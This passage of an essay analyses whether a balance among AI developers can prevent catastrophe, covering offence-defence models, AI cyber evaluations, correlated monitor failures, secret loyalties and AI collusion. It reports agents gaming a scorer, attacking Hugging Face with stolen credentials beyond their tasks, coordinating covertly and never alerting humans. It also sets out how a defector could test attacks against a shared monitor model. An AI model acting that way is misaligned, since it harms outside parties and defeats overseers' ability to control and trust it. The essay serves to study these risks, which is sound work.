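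Alexander worries more about people who misuse open models, but expects governments to react to a small disaster before a large one happens. AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, and he thinks the first few deaths would bring a ban. He thinks the best counterargument is that attacks are so rare that none may happen in between. If effectiveness doubled every four months, going from twice to a thousand times would take about three years. If terrorists made one AI-assisted attempt every two years on average, the chance of no attempt in those three years would be about 22 per cent. If effectiveness doubled every month, the interval would be nine months and the chance about 69 per cent. Alexander also expects AI to make attempts more frequent, which would lower both percentages. His conclusion has changed since 2015, but it still depends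 on how fast AI improves.

### Attack time and defence time

In their draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligent AI or several will survive to shape the future. Their model uses three lengths of time: how long the leading AI needs to prepare an attack, how long the next AI needs to prepare a defence, and how far the second lags behind the first. A single power survives if

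attack time < lag + defence time.

This resembles the earlier race between escape time and the rivals' response, except that the defender starts preparing as soon as it is capable, without waiting to detect anything. Its defence must still take less time to prepare than the attack, and the difference must be greater than the whole lag.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat the lag between developers, the attack time and the defence time as uncertain, and calculate the chance that only one power survives. With an average lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 days and a defence time of 3 days, a single survivor is almost certain. With a lag of 15 days, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, the chance is about 0.3 per cent. The units do not matter as long as all three times use the same one. If AI developers are months apart and attacks take days, the model predicts a single winner.

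That prediction is probably too pessimistic for today's developers, because the model assumes that the second AI cannot prepare any defence until it is as capable as the leader was when the leader's attack began. Organizations can use weaker AIs, and people, to repair their networks before then. The model also assumes that a successful attack disables the victim permanently.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then suppose that the AIs weigh their chances of success. An attacker that would lose nothing by failing will attack however small its chance, so threats of sanctions or retaliation help deter it. More rivals help too, because the attacker has to divide its resources and win against each of them. If it has an independent 95 per cent chance against any one rival, its chance of beating all ten is 60 per cent, and of beating all twenty 36 per cent. Having many rivals protects the world from a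 single ruler, but much less from destruction, because an attacker that fails to beat all ten may still have destroyed nine of them.

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages attacks. An AI that may be behind has less chance of success and more reason to fear that someone else will attack first, so it prefers to defend. In Fearon's account, uncertainty about strength can cause war because it makes a bargain harder to reach. That effect is absent from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model because they assume that the AIs will not bargain.

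Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that several surviving AIs would be safer for humanity than one. If each AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, a single survivor probably would not share them, but about a tenth of a large population would. That tenth can protect people only if defence is feasible. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that humans could die as bystanders in a long war between AIs, and warn that having more AI projects makes it harder to agree not to build dangerous systems, or to find and disable those that are built.

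### Looking for the same flaws

The offence-defence balance can change as both sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that attackers tend to benefit first and defenders later. For example, an attacker can walk around a wall that covers half a border, so building the second half helps the defender much more than building the first.

They apply the idea to *zero days*, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and fixes D, with each side searching at random. As long as neither A nor D exceeds N, the attacker can expect to hold

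A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are as follows.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws the attacker can expect | Chance that it has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 99% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 7 | 2.1 | 99% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

The second column rises and then falls, as Garfinkel and Dafoe describe. But if a single flaw is enough for a disaster, the last column matters more, and it barely improves until the defender has found every flaw.

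Many defenders help here if they use the same software and share the flaws they find. Suppose five organizations each find two of the ten flaws at random. An attacker that also finds two can expect 1.6 usable flaws against each organization if they don't share. If they do, they find about 6.7 flaws between them on average, and the attacker can expect only 0.66 usable ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone with an interest in fixing a flaw as one defender, so their results already assume this cooperation.

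They also assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides search with similar AI tools, their discoveries will probably overlap more, which favours the defender. Their model also leaves out the new flaws that programmers introduce. They expect defenders to win in the long run if defenders' tools can find most flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

The same question arises for AI models themselves, which attackers can manipulate with carefully worded text. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) shows that if the number of possible attacks is finite, repeated testing and repair will eventually block them all, provided that testers can still find each remaining attack, repairs work and later updates do not undo them. With 1,000 possible attacks and at least a 5 per cent chance of finding each remaining one in every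 round, 231 rounds are enough to be 99 per cent confident that all are blocked. If new attacks keep being added, testers will eventually block any particular one, but some may always remain unblocked.

Majumdar and Chavan also show that faster repair can shorten a break-in without making it less likely. A defector that wants to use a rival's data centre for years loses most of its gain if the rival expels it within an hour, but an hour may be enough for one that only wants to wipe the machines.

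### Finding is easier than fixing

The UK's AI Security Institute tests how well AI models can attack simulated networks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one test, a 32-step break-in at a company, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. At that point no model had completed another test, which simulates an industrial control system. By late May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed both.

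AISI also found that Mythos Preview kept improving as it used more computing power, up to the test's limit, so an attacker with more chips would probably get further with the same model. But the simulated networks have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results are better evidence about poorly guarded networks than about a watchful rival's systems.

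Tests on real products suggest the same. The security company Irregular asked models to attack current software and hardware in which it had planted no flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's newer model succeeded at 63 per cent of the easy tasks and 30 per cent of the medium ones, compared with 14 and 15 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

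AI helps defenders too. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on contests in which AI agents attacked and defended live systems. The difference between attackers' and defenders' success was not statistically significant when defenders had to keep their services running as well as block intruders. The models on both sides were much weaker than today's. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes an American government competition in which one AI system found 77 per cent and fixed 61 per cent of the flaws that the organizers had planted.

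The best evidence on defence comes from Project Glasswing. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Anthropic and these partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that an older Claude model had found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks a few months earlier.

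Fixing the flaws has been much slower than finding them, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic (2026) has since published figures for flaws of every severity. By 2 November, its models had found 37,966 possible flaws, and Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had patched 629.

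Two months earlier, there had been 421 patches. At that pace, maintainers will need more than three years to clear the reports they already have, although some will turn out to be false alarms. Anthropic estimated in June that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. AISI's tests also show that open-weight models trail the leaders in cyber skills by less than the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025. On these figures, the defenders' head start will end long before they have fixed everything.

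Critics doubt some of Anthropic's figures. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) criticises Anthropic for withholding the details, and disputes that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic's detailed ledger listed only 202 fixed flaws, while its dashboard showed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check these numbers. The backlog may therefore be less dangerous than it looks, though both critics agree that patching is far behind.

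AI-run organizations might patch faster than volunteers. Companies that used another Claude model on their own code fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they didn't have to wait for anyone else. They still have to check that a repair doesn't break something. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) points out that attackers can adapt immediately, while defenders have to keep their systems running and compatible with everything that depends on them.

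### Fewer hands or better defences

If a capability allows its holder to destroy far more than others can protect, the obvious response is to let very few organizations have it. If each organization has a 1 per cent chance of attempting a catastrophic defection in a given year, as assumed earlier, reducing the number of holders from twenty to three cuts the chance of at least one attempt from 18 to 3 per cent. Restriction is also easier to reverse than release, because a government can release a model later if it proves harmless, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

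Restricting advanced AI to a small group makes a destructive attack less likely, but it also makes it easier for the group's members to seize power, because everyone else is less able to resist them. Somebody also has to find and stop unauthorized projects, which gets harder as training gets cheaper. An enforcer strong enough to do this everywhere might be the dominant power that a balance among rivals was supposed to prevent.

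Project Glasswing shows how restricting access can strengthen the organization that controls it. By November, Anthropic had found nearly 33,000 possible flaws in other people's software that it had not yet reported to the maintainers. The delay was reasonable, because checking reports takes time and maintainers were already overloaded. There is no sign that Anthropic has misused any of the flaws. But the same defensive work would give a less scrupulous developer many ways into its rivals' systems.

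Vitalik Buterin wants to avoid this choice. In an interview with the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, he took two fears equally seriously: that uncontrolled AI will kill everyone, and that an organization given enough power to prevent this will become an inescapable tyranny. He proposes *defensive acceleration*, which means developing technologies that protect people faster than those that threaten them. If defence becomes easy enough, many organizations can safely have powerful AI. He thinks further technological development could turn out well or terribly, but that stopping it would be dangerous too.

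In the example of the cities, defence can work even if it costs more than attack. Nineteen defenders with 380 million dollars can protect all 100 cities once protection costs 3.8 million per city, even if an attack costs 1 million. With nine defenders, the cost of protection would have to fall to 1.8 million per city. More defenders therefore help when defence is close to affordable, and better defensive technology can bring the cost down to that point.

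Defensive acceleration is difficult because many tools help both attackers and defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this is true of software for finding flaws. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders need this offensive skill anyway, because they cannot predict attacks without practising them on their own systems. In biology, the safety report cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it. Buterin points to the COVID-19 vaccines, which scientists developed within a year, extraordinarily fast but still slow compared with a virus that spreads around the world in weeks.

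A model of war between two states suggests that, for conflicts over data centres, improving defence a little could make matters worse before improving it a lot makes them better. In the model, from *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, the states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when the balance is in the middle, because they then spend heavily on deterrence and their wars are large when they happen. When attack has a large advantage, wars are more likely but quicker and smaller, though that would not be much comfort if the attack were an engineered pandemic.

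Buterin is also unsure that competitors would stay closely matched, since whoever made one sudden breakthrough could then make all the others first. Better defences would give the other competitors more time, but those defences would have to work against attacks nobody has seen before.

Early access for defenders combines the two remedies by restricting a dangerous model at first and using the delay to strengthen everyone else. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had added about 150 organizations to the project, and that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If 200,000 users had access and one in 10,000 misused it or let it be stolen, attackers would have twenty ways to get the same tools. Anthropic could reduce this risk by keeping the model on its own servers and monitoring its use,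 but the defenders would then depend on Anthropic.

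## What if the rivals' AI systems fail together or collude?

Organizations that defend themselves with the same AI model may overlook the same attacks. Much of the strength of the balance-of-power argument so far comes from the assumption that each rival notices things and makes decisions separately.

Suppose five organizations watch a sixth, and each has a 30 per cent chance of missing a defection. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.24 per cent. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance is 30 per cent, and four of the five watchers add nothing. The second case is an example of *correlated failure*, in which several systems fail in the same way at the same time because of a shared cause.

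Even a small shared weakness can account for most of the defections that every watcher misses. Suppose a flaw in software that all five watchers use hides 3 per cent of defections from everyone, and the rest of their mistakes are independent. Each watcher still misses 30 per cent overall, but the chance that all five miss a defection is 3.2 per cent, thirteen times as high as it would be if all their mistakes were independent. Adding fifty more watchers with the same software could not bring it below 3 per cent.

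The shared flaw hardly affects ordinary defections. With honest income of 1 a year, as in the earlier examples, it lowers the limit on the gain from about 19 to 18.4. But with the prize of 10,000, rivals could tolerate at most a 0.15 per cent chance of escape. If a defector that nobody notices always escapes, six independent watchers are enough to keep the chance that low, but watchers with the shared flaw can't do so however many there are.

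Correlated failures harm resistance less than they harm detection, because detection takes only one alert watcher while resistance depends on the rivals' combined strength. If the defector of strength 3 faces five rivals of strength 1, at a decisiveness (m) of 2, and each rival has a 10 per cent chance of being out of action when it strikes, the defector wins 32 per cent of the time on average if the rivals fail independently and 34 per cent if they fail together. But these figures assume that failures are random. A defector that can cause a common failure will wait until it can disable all five rivals and face no resistance.

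### Same model, same mistakes

A defector can exploit a shared supplier. If five organizations monitor their networks with the same commercial model, the defector can buy access to that model and test its attack until it finds a version the model misses. All five organizations will probably miss that version. If one of them uses a different monitor that the defector cannot test against, there is still a 70 per cent chance that somebody notices. Rivals therefore have a reason to keep their detection methods private, even when they tell each other about the software flaws they find.

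Buying AI systems from different developers reduces the risk of shared failures less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has three wrong answers, random guesses would match a third of the time. Models from the same provider made more similar mistakes, but the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even across providers. The figure comes from test questions, so it doesn't transfer directly to network security, but it does suggest that five leading models would provide less protection than five independent watchers.

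The spread of AI technology that makes rivals strong enough to resist a defector can also make their systems less independent and vulnerable to the same attack. A follower that trains its model on the outputs of the leader's model may also copy that model's blind spots, and a stolen model has all of them.

Ordinary software has already caused competitors' systems to fail together. In July 2024, the company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers with a faulty update to its security software. Competing airlines cancelled flights on the same morning, and hospitals postponed treatment.

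### Loyal to somebody else

A supplier could also make its systems fail on purpose. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. One danger it describes is a *secret loyalty*, where an AI system appears to serve its users and the law but covertly serves someone else.

The chief executive of an AI company might create such loyalties without any other human knowing. Suppose AI systems that obey the chief executive have replaced most of the company's engineers. The chief executive tells them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and those models build the same loyalty into their successors. Years later, an army buys robots that run on one of these successors. The robots pass every security test and then join a coup. Forethought points out that a whole AI workforce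 could derive from a few compromised systems, so having many robots, or many organizations that use them, offers no protection.

This requires AI far more advanced than today's, though researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they get a signal to act on it. A secret loyalty would be hardest to find if the company's technology were well ahead of the inspectors'. Forethought considers the danger much greater when a single project leads, but still serious when several companies are equally capable.

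Its remedies include audits of models and their training data, tests by several independent groups, and a rule that armed forces buy AI from several providers. Using more providers raises the chance that at least one is compromised. If each supplier has an independent 2 per cent chance of having hidden a loyalty in its systems, an army with one supplier has a 2 per cent chance of being compromised. With four suppliers, the chance that at least one has done so is almost 8 per cent, although the chance that all four have is less than one in six million. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much of the army a plotter needs. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Four suppliers therefore make the country safer only if the forces with loyal systems would fight those with compromised ones.

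Even organizations with separate suppliers and honest systems may act alike because they want the same thing. Vitalik Buterin distinguishes between having many actors and having many motives. Companies that share a strong motive, such as profit, tend to move in the same direction when nothing opposes that motive. Twenty AI companies that gain from weaker privacy rules will all lobby for them, and none has a reason to expose the others. A university, trade union or church could be much weaker than any of these companies and still be a more useful watcher, because it has different reasons to object.

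### Would AI systems side with one another?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that if twenty superintelligent systems with different goals shared a world with humans, the natural outcome would be for the systems to cooperate with one another and not with humans. Such systems might read each other's code to confirm that promises will be kept. Humans could not reliably do this, so they would be left out of the agreement.

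The contest formula shows why such a bargain could be attractive. At m = 2, a system of strength 1 that attacks humans of strength 1.5 wins about 31 per cent of the time, while two such systems acting together win 64 per cent. The two systems can work together without liking each other's goals if they can agree on how to divide what they take.

The opposing view is that AI systems with different goals would treat one another as threats. The strongest could eventually remove the others, so each member of an alliance would have reason to betray it before another member did. A system could also report a competitor's plans to humans, which would remove the competitor and earn the informer some trust. If one system came close to dominating everyone, all the others would have an interest in helping humans stop it.

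New competitors would also put these systems under time pressure. Suppose a system has a 1 per cent chance of overpowering humans this year, and would then have to defeat every other AI system in a contest that each is equally likely to win. If its chance against humans doubles every year while the number of AI systems triples, its overall chance falls by a third each year it waits. Its best option is to attack immediately, although it will almost certainly fail, and humans would get many warnings from such failures. But if the number of systems grows by only half each year, its overall chance rises by a third each year, so it does better to stay quiet until it is strong.

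Many goals can be partly satisfied, which weakens the case for conflict, because that case relies heavily on the assumption that only one system can get what it wants. If one system wants as many factories as possible and another wants as many data centres as possible, each can have half the available land. Like Fearon's states, systems with different aims need not fight if they can make a bargain and keep it.

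Yudkowsky's prediction depends on the AI systems being able to keep a pact with one another. The pact would have to be self-enforcing, so whatever makes promises between AI-run organizations more reliable could also make conspiracies more reliable. A tool that lets one developer verify that another's system will respect a treaty might also let the two systems verify that each will keep a secret pact.

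Conspirators must also keep their agreement secret, and every new member could expose it. If each of twenty systems has an independent 5 per cent chance of informing, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. If all twenty are copies of one model and decide alike, that chance falls to 5 per cent. The similarity of the systems may therefore matter more than their number.

### High prices without a conspiracy

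Pricing experiments show that AI systems can act against outsiders' interests without any agreement or communication. Emilio Calvano and three other economists reported the best-known ones in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They put two simple learning programs in a simulated market. Each program repeatedly set a price, received the other's past prices as input, and learned by trial and error which choices earned it the most. The economists did not instruct the programs to cooperate or give them a way to communicate.

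The programs still learned to charge high prices. Their profits were typically 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the economists forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and then both gradually returned to the higher level. The programs had learned to punish a defector, as rivals are meant to do in the balance-of-power argument, but here the defector was the seller that offered customers a better price.

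Adding competitors weakened this behaviour but did not end it. In the standard version of the experiment, extra profit was about 85 per cent of the maximum with two sellers, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. The programs also needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, which would take many centuries for a shop that changes its prices daily.

Language models learn faster because they start with a lot of knowledge. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). They gave pricing agents based on GPT-4 ordinary instructions to earn long-run profit, and the agents reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Small, seemingly harmless changes in the wording of the instructions considerably affected how high the prices went.

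These were simulated markets with few sellers and stable conditions, so real prices might behave differently. But if AI-run companies did settle on high prices this way, there would be no meeting, email or agreement for an investigator to find.

Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that agents that are each safe alone can form an unsafe system when they interact, so testing every agent separately is not enough. They add that agents may be able to hide coordination in messages that even an observer who reads everything could not distinguish from innocent conversation. This is a claim about what is possible, since they deliberately look for threats that nobody has yet seen in wide use. If they are right, rivals cannot rely on communication records alone to find a conspiracy.

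### What the agents in the Hugging Face attack did

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is much more direct evidence of how AI agents respond to one another's misconduct. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

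Each agent had its own hacking task and was supposed to work alone. The test designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets could not be hacked by the permitted method. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used. About 1,200 agents left messages there. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts.

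Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been using this message board for at least four hours before the attack started. More than 90 per cent joined in, some perhaps only briefly. Many recognized that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their tasks, and some considered whether the attack was ethical. One gave its reasons for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

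A few agents held back. One recognized another's uploads as malicious and decided not to take part. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's servers because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials. A third found a way to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. A fourth vetoed the email as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the third obeyed. This shows that one agent's objection can stop another, although the objecting agent had probably joined the attack itself.

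None of the agents warned a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting was not part of their task, and others saw no way to do it and did not look for one. Some raised the problem on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority. If each of the 1,200 agents had been 1 per cent likely to alert someone, about twelve would have done so.

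However, about 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one unreleased OpenAI research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI. The result is therefore closer to two systems making the same choice many times than to 1,200 independent decisions to stay silent. An OpenAI researcher also said that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of their behaviour. Agents from other companies have set up unauthorized message boards too, but that doesn't show whether agents from competing companies would protect one another.

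The agents cooperated even when it was against their own interests. Several ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help others. One agreed to end its run early for an experiment when other agents urged it to, though it had most of its budget left. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of buck-passing, so a defector whose AI systems behaved like this could have an advantage over a less united coalition of rivals.

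This partly supports Yudkowsky. Within hours of the first message, more than 50 agents were exchanging information. When impersonation became a problem, at least 19 of them posted cryptographic keys so they could prove which messages were theirs. But the agents did not have to settle conflicting goals, because one agent's success took nothing from another, and they rarely traded favours explicitly. They also wasted effort, overwrote each other's files and ignored requests to wait. One gave the rest only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. The episode is good evidence that copies of a model can work together quickly, but weak evidence about systems with different goals.

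The investigation also had a correlation problem. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to delegate most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These copies often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. For example, when an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the copy that summarized this did not make clear that it was deceptive. A second copy, asked to check, said the first might have overstated the concern. The investigators found no evidence that the copies were lying, but could not rule it out. A competitor's model might have made different mistakes, which would have made some mistakes easier to catch.

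### Agents that inform

Developers could try to build AI systems that report one another. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes explicitly rewarding whistleblower agents for exposing collusion. In one version, an agent receives a bounty if an overseer confirms its report of suspicious behaviour. In another, "shadow agents" watch prices and messages without competing, so they have nothing to gain from colluding. Other agents would deliberately disturb a market to see whether the competitors keep coordinating.

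Even uncertain reports can be useful, because a moderate chance of exposure can deter collusion. But an agent must expect to gain more from reporting than from colluding. Suppose it expects to gain 10 from collusion and would receive 40 for a confirmed report. If overseers can confirm only 20% of true reports, the expected reward for reporting is 8, so the agent keeps quiet. If they can confirm 30%, the expected reward rises to 12, and reporting becomes the better choice. Improving investigations could therefore matter as much as increasing rewards.

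Bounties also depend on agents caring about their own reward. Some agents in the Hugging Face case gave up their chance of success to help the others, so a bounty might not have persuaded them. Shadow agents from a different developer seem more promising against such loyalty, since they would have less in common with the agents they watch.

*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that artificial agents should be able to break confidentiality when the public good requires it, and that the law should protect and perhaps mandate such whistleblowing. It is a position paper and does not test how agents behave, but there is some evidence that current models can blow the whistle. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes emailed journalists or the authorities about serious wrongdoing by its user, in tests where its instructions encouraged bold action and it had the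 tools to do so. The agents at OpenAI had no obvious route to a human, and giving them one would be easy to try.

An organization that plans to defect would remove its AI systems' tendency to report wrongdoing, or buy models without it. Whistleblowing could still work if the defector relied on another company's model and could not retrain it. Honest organizations also have reason to be wary of systems that report wrongdoing. An outsider might trick such a system into revealing secrets, or the system could misread an innocent document and accuse the organization of a crime. A confidential channel to an inspector who checks each report before acting would reduce both risks.

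### Who gets the benefit of a balance?

Suppose that all this works, and the leading organizations' systems are independent, honest and alert to one another. They may still protect only themselves.

Three powers eliminated Poland as a state while keeping a balance among themselves. At the time of the first partition, in 1772, Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria was alarmed by how much Russia might gain. Frederick the Great of Prussia promoted a plan for all three to take land from Poland instead, and together they took almost a third of its territory. None of them gained enough to frighten the others, and they avoided a war with each other.

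Poland then tried to protect itself. It signed a defensive treaty with Prussia in 1790 and adopted a new constitution in 1791 that strengthened its government. When Russia invaded in 1792, Prussia refused to help, and the next year it joined Russia in a second partition. In 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided what was left, and Poland did not return as an independent state until 1918.

Everyone could see immediately that Prussia had broken a commitment Poland relied on, yet Prussia gained land by it. The strongest neighbours were well matched, but those able to punish Prussia were taking land too. Checking whether the powers were equal would not have revealed the problem. If three powers hold 30 units each and a fourth country holds 10, the three can each take a third of it and remain equal.

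Leading AI companies could do something similar to their customers, workers or smaller competitors. For instance, three companies that each train models on other people's private data might all gain about equally, so none would fall behind. None could accuse the others without exposing itself. The people harmed would be in the same position as the state with 3 units out of 100 in the bargaining models described earlier, which no coalition needed.

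A balance of power does sometimes protect weak states. In 1839 the European powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, mainly because none of them wanted another to control it, and the arrangement lasted 75 years. When Germany invaded in 1914, Britain went to war. Britain's leaders cared who held the coast opposite their own, and Germany could not have compensated them for losing that security by offering a piece of Belgium. Poland had no such protector, since each of its strong neighbours preferred taking a share of Poland to leaving it independent.

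People outside the leading organizations would be safe only if harming them also cost at least one organization strong enough to matter something that the others could not easily compensate it for. A government that depends on these people's votes might qualify, provided it does not depend even more on the companies. A competitor that wants them as customers might too, but only if it cannot earn more by mistreating them in the same way.

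Outsiders would also have to find out about the harm. If all the leading organizations profit from it, reporting one to another achieves nothing, so some of the monitors would have to be accountable to the public or to a court.

Most of all, outsiders would need to control something the leaders cannot do without. Until now that has often been their own labour. Forethought observes that even a dictator relies on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, any of whom can refuse. Organizations whose AI systems do all their work have less to fear from a strike, so outsiders would need other leverage, such as ownership of the land, power stations and chip factories that the organizations use, or laws that let a court shut down a data centre. They would probably have to secure this leverage while the organizations still need their labour, because afterwards they would have much less to bargain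 with.
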